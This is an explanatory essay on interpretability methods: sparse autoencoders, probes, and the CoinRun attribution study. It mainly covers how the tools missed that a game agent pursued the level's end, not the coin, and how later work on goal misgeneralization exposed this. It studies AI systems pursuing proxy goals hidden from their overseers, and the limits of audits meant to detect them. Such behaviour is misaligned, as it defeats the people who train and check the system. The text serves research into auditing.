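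Other failures are more a matter of engineering. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may rarely or never activate, and several features may duplicate one another. Researchers have found ways to reduce both problems. However, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, designs that score better on accuracy and sparsity, which are easy to measure during training, do not reliably do better when researchers use the features.

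The most practical criticism of sparse autoencoders came from comparing them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept from a layer's activations. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features, most clearly on prompts unlike those in the training data. The team responded by giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

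If learned features were the concepts that a model really uses, one would expect a classifier built from them to do better on unfamiliar inputs, not worse. The result is therefore good evidence against the stronger claims for autoencoders, but weaker evidence against using them to search for something unknown. A probe needs labelled examples, and an auditor who doesn't know a model's objective can't label examples of it. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may never use.

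### The division of labour by 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* roughly recommends sparse autoencoders for exploring which features exist, and probes or other supervised methods, which are more direct, when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. It also covers LatentQA, a newer approach that trains a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. This could spare researchers much of the labelling, but the model's answers might be wrong, so researchers need to check them against something else.

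Attribution graphs have spread beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring learned features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. Even with better tools, the graphs include only some of the features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, limited attribution to the 7,500 most influential features on each input to keep the graphs to a manageable size.

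Weight-sparse models have led some researchers to return to the Clarity team's original practice of interpreting one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model used as a control. The researchers developed their method on sparse models partly so that it would be ready for dense models if someone finds a way to divide their weights into equally interpretable parts.

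## Interpretability tools applied to a game-playing agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, also published in *Distill*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied the Clarity team's tools to an agent that plays a video game and is rewarded only for touching a coin. If looking inside a network can reveal its objective, a small agent with such a simple reward should be one of the easier cases. The researchers had a broader aim, which was to see what a strong agent had learned and why it sometimes failed. Jacob Hilton did most of the work, Cammarata devised the method for editing the network, and Olah did the initial exploration of the models and guided the project.

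In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda named the CoinRun study as one of the two main attempts he had seen to reverse-engineer a system trained by reinforcement learning. In the other, researchers searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that human players use. Nanda, a specialist in language models, warned that he did not know the field well.

### The game and the network

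Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed the game, CoinRun, to study whether agents can handle levels they have never seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left of each level, and the coin lies at the far right, beyond buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits of lava. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The coin always gives the same reward.

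A program builds each level from one of about four billion random seeds, so an agent can train on a new layout every time. This matters because agents are good at memorizing. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. The levels vary much less in appearance than in layout. According to *Network Randomization* (2019), CoinRun has 34 themes for backgrounds, 6 for the ground, 5 for the character and 9 for obstacles.

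At each step, the agent's network receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. The network has no memory, so it could not normally tell how fast the character is moving. The version of the game that Hilton and colleagues used therefore paints two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades indicate horizontal and vertical speed. The agent then chooses one of nine actions, three of which do nothing.

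The network begins with five convolutional layers, named 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a. The first has 16 channels and the others have 32 each. The Clarity team's other articles usually call a channel a neuron. Two dense layers follow, with 256 and 512 units, and each unit connects to every output of the previous layer. The last layer produces ten numbers. One is for the value function, and the policy converts the other nine into a probability for each action.

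Hilton and colleagues simplified an existing design to make the network easier to interpret. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to help most. It concentrated the object detectors in a single layer, 2b, whereas with more layers they were spread out and mixed with less interpretable ones. The agent still played the game very well after about two billion steps of training, but an auditor examining someone else's model can't change its architecture.

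Since the coin is the only source of reward, the value function amounts to an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level, discounted for the time it will take. If the agent has a probability p of reaching the coin and needs n more steps, a perfect estimate would be roughly

V = p × 0.999ⁿ

A coin the agent is certain to reach in 51 steps has a value of 0.95, and one it is certain to reach in 20 steps has a value of 0.98, so a rise in the value estimate can mean that success has become more likely or only that it is closer.

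### Dividing the value estimate among the objects on screen

Two convolutional layers and three dense ones separate layer 2b from the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues did not trace the weights through all of these. They used attribution instead, treating the network as two functions in sequence:

V(x) = F(A(x))

Here x is the image, A calculates the activations in layer 2b, and F calculates the value estimate from them. The simplest way to divide V among the activations is to multiply each one by the slope of F, the rate at which the estimate changes as that activation rises. This goes wrong when F levels off. Suppose the estimate depended on only one activation, equalled the activation between 0 and 1, and stayed at 1 above that. At an activation of 2, the slope would be zero, so the activation would get no credit even though it alone determines the estimate.

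Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues chose, averages the slope along a path. All the activations in the layer start at zero and grow in proportion until they reach their actual levels:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average slope, and α measures progress along the path. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which gives the activation full credit. The same bookkeeping works for any number of activations:

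sum of all attributions = V(x) − F(0)

F(0) is the estimate the network would produce if every activation in layer 2b were zero, and it was of the same order as the average estimate. Hilton and colleagues calculated the slope at ten points along the path, so the sum is approximate. They described positive attribution as "good news" and negative attribution as "bad news".

Individual shares can be wrong even when they add up to the right total. They depend on the choice of zero as a starting point, and the path from there may pass through combinations of activations that never occur in the game. Like an attribution graph, the result applies only to a single input.

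With 32 channels at every position, a single frame still yields far too many numbers to look at. Hilton and colleagues reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization. They calculated attributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a matrix M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then looked for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

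M ≈ HD

Each row of D is a direction in the 32 channels, and H gives the amount of each direction at each position. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so directions can add to one another but can't cancel. Attributions can be negative, however, so the researchers put the positive and negative values in separate rows and dropped the minus signs. For example, a position with attributions of 0.03 and −0.02 in two channels becomes two rows, (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.02).

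The same procedure also finds meaningful directions when applied to activations. But when limited to a few directions, factorizing attributions usually picked out objects that were more important, because it accounts for both what a channel responds to and whether it affects the estimate. Each resulting direction was nearly a single channel. Most of the objects that mattered seem to have had their own channel in this small network, unlike in the later layers of InceptionV1.

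The factorization selects features that affect the value estimate, so it would not select for a feature that affected only the choice of action. Integrated gradients works equally well for the nine policy outputs, but the directions came from the value function.

### Why feature visualization produced clouds of colour

The next step was to find out what each direction responded to. For InceptionV1, the Clarity team would have started by optimizing an image to excite the direction. On the CoinRun network, this method produced recognizable patterns only for the first layer, and featureless clouds of colour for later layers.

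Hilton and colleagues tried many ways to improve these pictures, but none made a noticeable difference. They varied the amount of jitter, penalized extreme colours, and excited directions instead of single channels. They also tried exaggerating the activations of a real frame instead of maximizing activation. Finally, they retrained the agent on noisy images and on a version of the game with randomly generated characters and objects.

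Their explanation is that CoinRun does not require much visual ability. The game draws its objects from a small stock of images, so the network can recognize a buzzsaw from a small configuration of pixels without representing anything like its shape. Such shortcuts are reliable on frames from the game but respond unpredictably across the space of all possible images, which is what optimization searches. This explanation also fits the observation that attribution was concentrated in very few places. In one frame that the researchers examined, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total.

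So the researchers fell back on dataset examples. For each direction, they found the frames and positions where it was most active, displayed the patch of image around each position, and wrote a label by hand. Some labels are plain, such as "Coin" or "Step". Others are more tentative, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one ends in a question mark. Examples like these show only extreme cases. Every example for "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained a buzzsaw, but the direction was often active at platforms without one.

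Another difficulty was that a channel can serve different purposes in different parts of the frame, because the character is always in the centre and the speed squares are always in the corner. Hilton and colleagues therefore also found the frame that most strongly activated each direction at each position. The coin direction responded to coins, but in the top left corner it also responded strongly to the white square that indicates movement to the right at full speed. The left half of the coin direction's picture was mostly blank, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and so never appeared in the left half of a frame.

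Without feature visualization, the researchers had no pictures that could separate the cause of a response from whatever accompanies it. Examples from the game can't separate two things that always appear together in it. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft that also uses CoinRun, proposes another way to recover causal information from gradients. The method simulates the game inside a neural network, so researchers can calculate which parts of the simulated frames lead the agent to act. The results would depend on the simulation being accurate in the situations that matter.

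### Failures and false alarms

Hilton and colleagues built an interface that plays a recording of the agent and colours each object according to its direction and its effect on the value estimate. They first used it to diagnose failures. The trained agent failed about one level in 200, and they could usually work out why in the cases they explored.

The agent's lack of memory often contributed to its failures. In one case, an enemy blocked a buzzsaw from view while the character was in mid-air. The agent steered too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform the character was about to land on dropped below the frame, and the character fell short. Chance also contributed, because the agent draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities and occasionally draws a poor one. The researchers call their published examples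 "cherry-picked" and give no count of how many failures they could explain.

To find errors that did not end in death, they looked for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. The measure they used, generalized advantage estimation, begins with the surprise at each step:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

This is the reward received, plus the discounted estimate for the new situation, minus the earlier estimate. The measure adds later surprises with decreasing weight:

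advantage(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

with γ at 0.999 and λ at 0.95. An unusually large result means either that something unexpected happened in the game or that one of the estimates was wrong.

This search turned up two false alarms, which the researchers called hallucinations. In one, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. By the formula for a perfect estimate, a coin that the agent was sure to reach would have to come about 30 steps closer to produce this rise. The interface traced the jump to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall and had activated the coin direction. In the other, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the character, blue-grey and crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw direction.

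Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did, but they are the most direct evidence in the article that something that looks like a coin raises the value estimate, since the estimate rose when no coin was present. The second error also exposed a limit of the attributions. In that frame, most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and much of the total fell outside the chosen directions. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They suspected that unusual frames had too little influence on the factorization because it weighted every frame equally. That would matter to an auditor, who is likely to care most about unusual frames.

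### Blinding the agent to one kind of object

So far the evidence had come mostly from looking at pictures and finding them reasonable. Hilton and colleagues then tested two of their labels by editing the network's weights, much as the Clarity team had proposed for circuits in InceptionV1. If a direction really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws without otherwise changing how it plays.

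For a direction v, the edit uses the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying a list of activations by P removes the part that lies along v. If v is (1, 0), activations of (4, 3) become (0, 3). The researchers multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so layer 2b went on detecting buzzsaws as before but no later layer received that signal. Because the directions were nearly single channels, the edit came close to deleting all the weights that lead out of one channel.

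The researchers made one edit to the agent for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The figures are the percentages of levels the agent failed, grouped by what killed the character.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
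| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits had the effects expected from the labels. Deaths from buzzsaws became more than 30 times as common after the first edit, and no other cause of death increased. The second edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%, a difference too large to be chance. This is probably because enemies can change direction, so an enemy that the agent failed to notice moving left may be moving right when it hits the character.

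The edit is better evidence of how the agent behaves than the attributions are. The attributions concern the value estimate, which the agent doesn't need in order to act. The edit changed what the agent did, so the policy must also use the buzzsaw direction.

The last row of the table shows that the edit only partly removed the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. An agent that could not detect them at all should have died about as often as the original agent did when they were invisible, but the edit produced only about 39% of that increase in deaths. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% before it began to damage the agent's other abilities. The researchers concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which their interface had not identified. This suggests that finding everything a network uses for some purpose is difficult, since the clearest buzzsaw feature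 accounted for less than half of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws, even in a small network designed to be readable.

### Diverse training and readable features

Layer 2b was much easier to interpret than the others. Earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized combinations of colours, and later ones responded to mixtures of objects that the researchers found hard to decipher. Nanda suggests thinking of an agent's network as three parts, one that processes the raw input, one that works out what to do, and one that converts the result into actions. In that division, nearly everything Hilton and colleagues could interpret belonged to the first part, whereas a goal would more naturally belong to the second.

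The interpretable layer dealt with the locations of objects, which CoinRun randomizes. The game uses few images and its rules are simple and fixed, but the layout is always new. Based on this, "Understanding RL Vision" proposes the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level.

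The "only if" half rests on the idea that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. When the training data lack variety, a network can do well by memorizing, so it does not need to learn general features. Hilton and colleagues were more cautious about the "if" half. Diversity does not guarantee interpretable features, since a feature must also be relevant to the task, but they expected it to be enough very often, because a lack of diversity is usually what stops networks from generalizing.

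They tested the hypothesis by training agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents per set size. Two researchers independently scored the eight features that the interface identified in each agent, without knowing how many levels the agent had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and if its effect on the value estimate made sense, which ruled out features for irrelevant background objects. The middle columns below show averages of the published results, and the last column shows the lowest and highest of the four scores.

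| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so watching them play those levels could not have separated the good agents from the bad. Their networks, however, were very different. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and the features detected pieces of background.

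Agents trained on more levels were clearly easier to interpret overall, but the trend was less consistent than the hypothesis suggests. Increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 1,000 made the agents noticeably better at new levels but no easier to interpret. Most of the improvement in interpretability came with further increases, when the agents already completed at least 90% of new levels. The interpretability scores were also subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

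Hilton and colleagues also acknowledged that the scoring was not completely blind, because a smooth value estimate reveals that an agent has memorized its levels. They stopped scoring when they thought the trend had become clear, which makes finding one more likely. They called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The failure of feature visualization was also inconclusive. A lack of visual variety might explain the clouds of colour, but adding variety had not removed them. Perhaps variety matters only when the task forces a network to deal with it, and the agent could ignore most of what the researchers had added.

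Later evidence from image models is indirect. Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger training datasets did not make vision models easier to interpret. If larger datasets are also more diverse, this is some evidence against a broad version of the hypothesis. But they compared trained models that differed in many ways, and ImageNet may already be diverse enough for the features they tested. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that Zimmermann and colleagues examined 80 features per model, out of the thousands that a typical model contains. A proper test would vary only the diversity of the training data, as the CoinRun experiment did.

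It would also need a better measure of interpretability. Hilton and colleagues left open exactly what makes a feature interpretable, and later researchers have not agreed on an answer. One option is to count the units that Net Dissect can match to a concept, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that matching a concept and being interpretable to people do not always go together.

CoinRun randomizes where the obstacles are but always puts the coin at the end of the level. If the hypothesis is right, nothing in training would push the network to represent the coin and the end of the level as separate goals, so examining its features might not show which one it is pursuing.

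### What the interface showed about the coin

Coins appeared in the interface as one of a handful of objects that mattered. The network had a direction for coins, and the examples for it were convincing. Attribution was normally positive for coins and negative for enemies and buzzsaws. The background shape that activated the coin direction raised the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues explained "good news" as anything that leads the agent to expect to collect the coin at the end of the level, which was a natural reading because nothing else in the game earns a reward.

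The evidence was weaker for coins than for buzzsaws. The two published edits removed hazards and left the coin direction in place, so no experiment showed that the policy used that direction. The signs of the attributions were also not fully reliable. Buzzsaws sometimes received positive attribution, which Hilton and colleagues tentatively explained by objects that occur together in the game, such as coins and the long walls at the end of every level. All the frames came from levels in which going to the coin meant going to the end.

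Someone looking at the interface could still easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin. When other researchers moved the coin to the middle of the level, agents trained on the standard game typically ignored it and continued to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result.

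## The goal that the CoinRun analysis missed

The simplest way to find out whether a CoinRun agent pursues the coin is to move the coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary game and then tested them on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers published a revised version in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

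### An agent that runs past the coin

These agents had a deeper network than the agent Hilton and colleagues had analysed, and they trained for 200 million steps instead of about two billion. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) checked whether this mattered by running the model published with *Understanding RL Vision* on the altered levels (jbkjr is Koch's username on the forum LessWrong). The model ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and continued to the right.

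An agent can get the coin by accident often enough to mislead anyone who looks only at scores. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A crude program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's better avoidance of hazards could explain the difference. The trained agent's score therefore doesn't show that it was seeking the coin. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent. Armstrong and one co-author worked for the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but these results agree with the other experiments.

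Koch and colleagues also tested how much variety in training would prevent the failure. They trained separate agents with the coin at a random position in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, then tested them all on levels where its position was always random. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agent ran to the end without it. Even 2% made a large difference. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post read the chart as showing that this share cut the failures to about a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. Perhaps they had learned that running right was not enough, but had not yet learned anything better.

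*Goal Misgeneralization*, a separate study, reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in a level. The network could evidently learn to pursue coins, but ordinary CoinRun gave it no reason to prefer them to the end of the level.

When Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to the agent, they mean a behavioural objective. "Reach the far right" is a useful description for predicting what the agent does, and they do not assume that the network represents it. In the 2022 version, they tried to make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a recorded path τ. One explanation is an "agent" that heads for some goal with occasional random moves. The other is a "device" that looks up an action according to what is directly ahead of it. If the two are equally likely at the outset, then

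p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

They tried this on paths through a grid of squares. For paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the alternative. The agent explanation was therefore about e^15.9, or eight million, times as probable. For paths that imitated a policy with one memorized route, which wandered at random from a new starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, and the agent explanation had a probability of about 7%. The researchers constructed these paths according to set rules and did not apply the calculation to CoinRun. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Even where it works, it uses only behaviour as evidence, so it cannot reveal an internal objective.

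### The original tools on the altered levels

The published interface had shown positive attribution for coins, yet the agent ran past them. jbkjr and Langosco wanted to know whether the value function still favoured the coin while the policy ignored it, or both ignored it. They applied the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to frames from the altered levels and found that the coin generally no longer received positive attribution.

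The researchers also repeated the search for directions. On ordinary levels, one direction clearly detected coins. On the altered levels, several directions had many coins among their examples, some alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins in all surroundings. The researchers called these results "somewhat inconclusive". The model was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they could not say how.

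A plain graph of the value estimate during one altered level was clearer. The estimate may have risen slightly in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the right wall. One level is weak evidence, but for the 2022 version Koch and colleagues averaged the estimate over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

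They also produced attribution maps, this time from the slope of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. They considered only the size of each attribution because, like Hilton and colleagues, they found the signs hard to interpret. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so they concluded that the wall seemed more important but that the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing averages gave a firmer answer and required no information about the network's interior beyond the value estimate.

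### Hilton's reply

In a comment on the post, Hilton did not dispute the main result and said he had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His reservations were about the re-analysis.

One problem was that CoinRun has two slightly different versions. Hilton and colleagues had trained their model on the original, which paints squares showing the character's speed in the top left corner. The altered levels came from a later version without those squares, so they differed from the published model's training levels more than Koch and Langosco may have realized. This could easily affect the coin direction, which also responded strongly to the square for full speed to the right. The behavioural result does not depend on the published model, because Koch and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on the later version.

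Hilton also pointed out that the re-analysis had used the altered levels twice, once to choose the directions and again to calculate their attributions. The factorization favours directions with large attributions, so if the old coin direction still had a small effect, it might have been dropped and seemed to vanish. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then calculating their attributions on altered ones.

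Even a genuine fall in attribution has two possible causes, because attribution multiplies a direction's activation by an average slope. In an invented example, an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.01 give an attribution of 0.02. The attribution falls to 0.005 if the activation alone drops to 0.5 or the slope alone drops to 0.0025. If the activation dropped, the network no longer recognizes the coin properly when the coin is away from the wall, so "coin" was the wrong label for the direction. If the slope dropped, the label was right, but later layers give the coin less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of the two and thought it would be interesting to check.

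He also warned that the examples for the new directions show only the strongest responses, so a direction that gives coins a small weight may still have coins in most of its examples. Finding coins among the examples for several directions is therefore weak evidence about what those directions mainly detect.

### Networks that agree until the coin moves

Hilton and colleagues had noticed part of the problem in 2020. To explain why attributions sometimes had an unexpected sign, they imagined that the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. A network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. In ordinary levels the effect would be much the same. If c is the contribution of the coin and w that of the wall, training requires only that

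c + w = 2

and any pair of numbers that satisfies this is equally accurate. Moving the coin separates them. The table below gives their two cases and adds two more, with all figures in percentage points. In the last case the estimate rises only if both objects are present, which a unit with ReLU can calculate as 2 × max(0, coin + wall − 1), where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

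| How the network values the objects | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone | Attribution to the coin in an ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for coin, +1 for wall | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 for coin, −1 for wall | +2 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| 0 for coin, +2 for wall | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| +2 only for both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Attribution can distinguish the first three networks on ordinary levels, even though their estimates are identical, because it measures contributions inside the network. But it cannot distinguish the first from the last. Integrated gradients raises the coin and wall activations together from zero. In the last network, the slope is 0 for the first half of this path and 2 for the second half, so each object gets an average of 1. An auditor who saw +1 for the coin would expect a coin alone to raise the estimate, but in that network it would have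 no effect.

The averages over 950 images suggest that the value functions of Koch and colleagues' agents were close to the third network. The published model is harder to classify. Its coins had positive attribution beside the end wall and mostly lost it elsewhere, which would fit a network that values the wall by itself and the coin only in combination with the wall. A coin detector that responds only near a wall would fit equally well. The original article contained a small clue to this, since the background shape that the model mistook for a coin was next to a wall.

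### A value estimate that does not choose the actions

These attributions all concern the value function, but the agent acts through its policy. Koch and colleagues found that the value function and the policy had failed in different ways.

They built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The value estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. The character kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases. If the policy had pursued high value estimates, the character would have stopped at the peak or come back to it. With no exceptions in 114 trials, the true rate of exceptions is probably below about 3%.

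So the value function favoured the wall, but the policy is better described as "move right". The researchers called this "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They think the two parts have different inductive biases, meaning that training tends to lead them to different solutions when several fit the data. In CoinRun, this might happen because the value function has to predict how soon the level will end, and the wall helps with that. The policy only has to choose a good action at each step, which is usually to go right, whether or not the wall is in view.

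This source of error is separate from the correlation between coin and wall. If Hilton and colleagues had explained the value function correctly on their first attempt, they would have concluded that it favoured the end wall, and someone who took this as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop there. The mistake is easy to make. In a comment on the post, the safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the re-analysis as showing that the policy and the value function both responded more to the wall than to the coin, although the attributions had covered only the value function.

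The tools work for the policy outputs too, so the limitation lay in which output Hilton and colleagues mainly studied.

### What ordinary levels could not show

The frames in the original analysis came from ordinary play, where the coin always appeared with the end wall. More frames of the same kind would have made the labels look better supported without making them more accurate.

The dataset examples had the same limitation. The ones that most strongly activated the coin direction could reasonably be labeled "Coin" or "Coin beside a wall". Choosing between the labels would require knowing how the direction responds to frames with a coin in an unusual place, which the game never produced.

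Blinding the agent to coins, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws, might not have revealed its goal on ordinary levels. If the blinded agent had still finished almost all of them, this would have suggested that it did not need to see the coin. But an agent that wanted the coin might have done the same if it had learned that coins are always to the right, because it would have run right in search of the coin and touched it at the end. The network's remaining ways of detecting coins might also have hidden any effect of the edit. The same edit would be much more informative on levels with the coin behind the character, where a coin-seeking agent should turn back before the edit but not after it.

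### Whether the method failed or nobody asked the right question

One interpretation of this episode is that the method failed, because the researchers had full access to a small network and knew its training reward exactly, yet a reader of their analysis would probably have inferred the wrong goal. The other is that Hilton and colleagues never asked what the agent would do if the coin and the end of the level were in different places. They wanted to know which objects the model detected and how these affected its predictions, and their edits confirmed the two labels they tested.

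The re-analysis partly tests whether the tools had merely lacked the right input. If so, they should have produced the right answer on frames from altered levels. To some extent they did, since the coin lost most of its attribution, which was a correct warning. But the directions became harder to label, and the evidence that settled the question came from a graph of the value estimate and from watching the agent.

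Defending the tools this way also has a problem. Once somebody has thought of moving the coin, a few minutes of video will show what the agent does, without anyone looking inside the network. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also uses no internals when it asks, roughly, whether the agent would still travel to the end of the level if it could get the coin without doing so. With the coin directly in front of it, the ordinary agent continues to the end, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for its choice. An agent trained with coins in varied positions stops heading for the end, so by this definition it intended to get the coin.

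An internal analysis would be useful in an audit if it suggested which counterfactual to test, and the original interface has a mixed record of doing so. The article's main illustration of attribution used four directions, which stood for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and characters moving right. None stood for walls, which turned out to matter a lot. A separate list of 16 directions, chosen by activation, did include long walls, and the discussion of unexpected signs described coins and long walls as always occurring together. A reader could have combined these two facts into a hypothesis and moved the coin. Apparently nobody did so until Koch and colleagues, who got the idea from the theory of learned optimization rather than from the interface.

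Armstrong and colleagues describe a more direct way to generate such questions. Their method looks for reward functions that fit the training data equally well but give different rewards for new images. Given parts of 50 altered levels without any rewards, it produced two candidates, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right side of the level. A person could then look at one image for each and choose. An agent trained on the chosen candidate got the coin in 71.70% of altered levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The method is proprietary. It also needed levels in which somebody had already moved the coin, so the result does not show that ordinary levels would have been enough.

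The second interpretation seems closer to the truth about the 2020 article, which did not claim to have identified the agent's goal. But it gives little reassurance about audits. CoinRun has one reward and a handful of objects, and its most important ambiguity is obvious in hindsight. A misleading proxy also doesn't have to coincide with the reward as closely as it did here. In another of Koch and colleagues' experiments, agents were rewarded for opening chests, and each chest required a key. After training in levels with few keys, the agents were tested in levels with many, where they went out of their way to collect far more keys than they could use. An auditor who looked only for objects that always accompany the reward would not have found the preference for keys.

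### What a circuit for the actions would have to show

A circuit-level study could go further than watching the agent, because it could explain why the agent runs right and therefore what it would do in levels that nobody has tried. It would have to start from the action outputs. The policy turns its scores into probabilities in such a way that

p(right) / p(left) = e^(score for right − score for left)

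Suppose that the coin is behind the character and that the score for "right" exceeds the score for "left" by 4, which makes the agent about 55 times as likely to press right. If the coin contributes −0.5 to this difference, then without the coin the difference would be 4.5, and the agent would be about 90 times as likely to press right. The network has a working circuit that draws the agent towards coins, but the circuit is too weak to turn it around. On video, the agent would seem to ignore the coin completely. Someone who found only the circuit would conclude that the agent pursues coins. The study would need to measure the coin's effect and compare it with the effects of everything else that influences the choice.

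The analysis would also have to distinguish several possible mechanisms. If the policy has a standing preference for moving right that nearby hazards interrupt, the difference in scores should stay high whether or not a wall or a coin is in view. If the policy steers by the end wall, the difference should reverse once the wall is behind the character, though the results with permeable walls suggest that it does not. If the policy steers by the coin, moving the coin from one side of the character to the other should reverse the preferred direction. Testing these predictions requires frames in which the coin and the wall vary independently.

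The researchers would then have to trace the relevant weights from the object detectors in layer 2b to the action scores, through later layers that Hilton and colleagues found hard to decipher. As with InceptionV1, a convincing account would predict the effects of edits in advance. It would also have to cover most of the network's behaviour, since the buzzsaw edit showed how much a single direction can leave out.

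An agent trained with coins in random positions would make a good control. Its behaviour shows that it pursues coins, so a sound method should find a strong path from its coin detector to its action scores. If the method cannot find the path in that agent, its failure to find one in the ordinary agent is not evidence that the path is absent there.

No one seems to have published such a study of CoinRun. Researchers have instead studied maze agents from the same line of work, as in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) and Trim and Grayston's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) may be the closest methodological advance. In it, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg object that attribution and probing reveal only correlations. They replaced the nonlinear steps in game-playing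 networks with bilinear ones, which multiply two weighted sums together, so that researchers can break down the weights mathematically. They found that these networks performed comparably to ordinary ones on games from the same collection as the later version of CoinRun, but the agent they examined for a goal also solved mazes.

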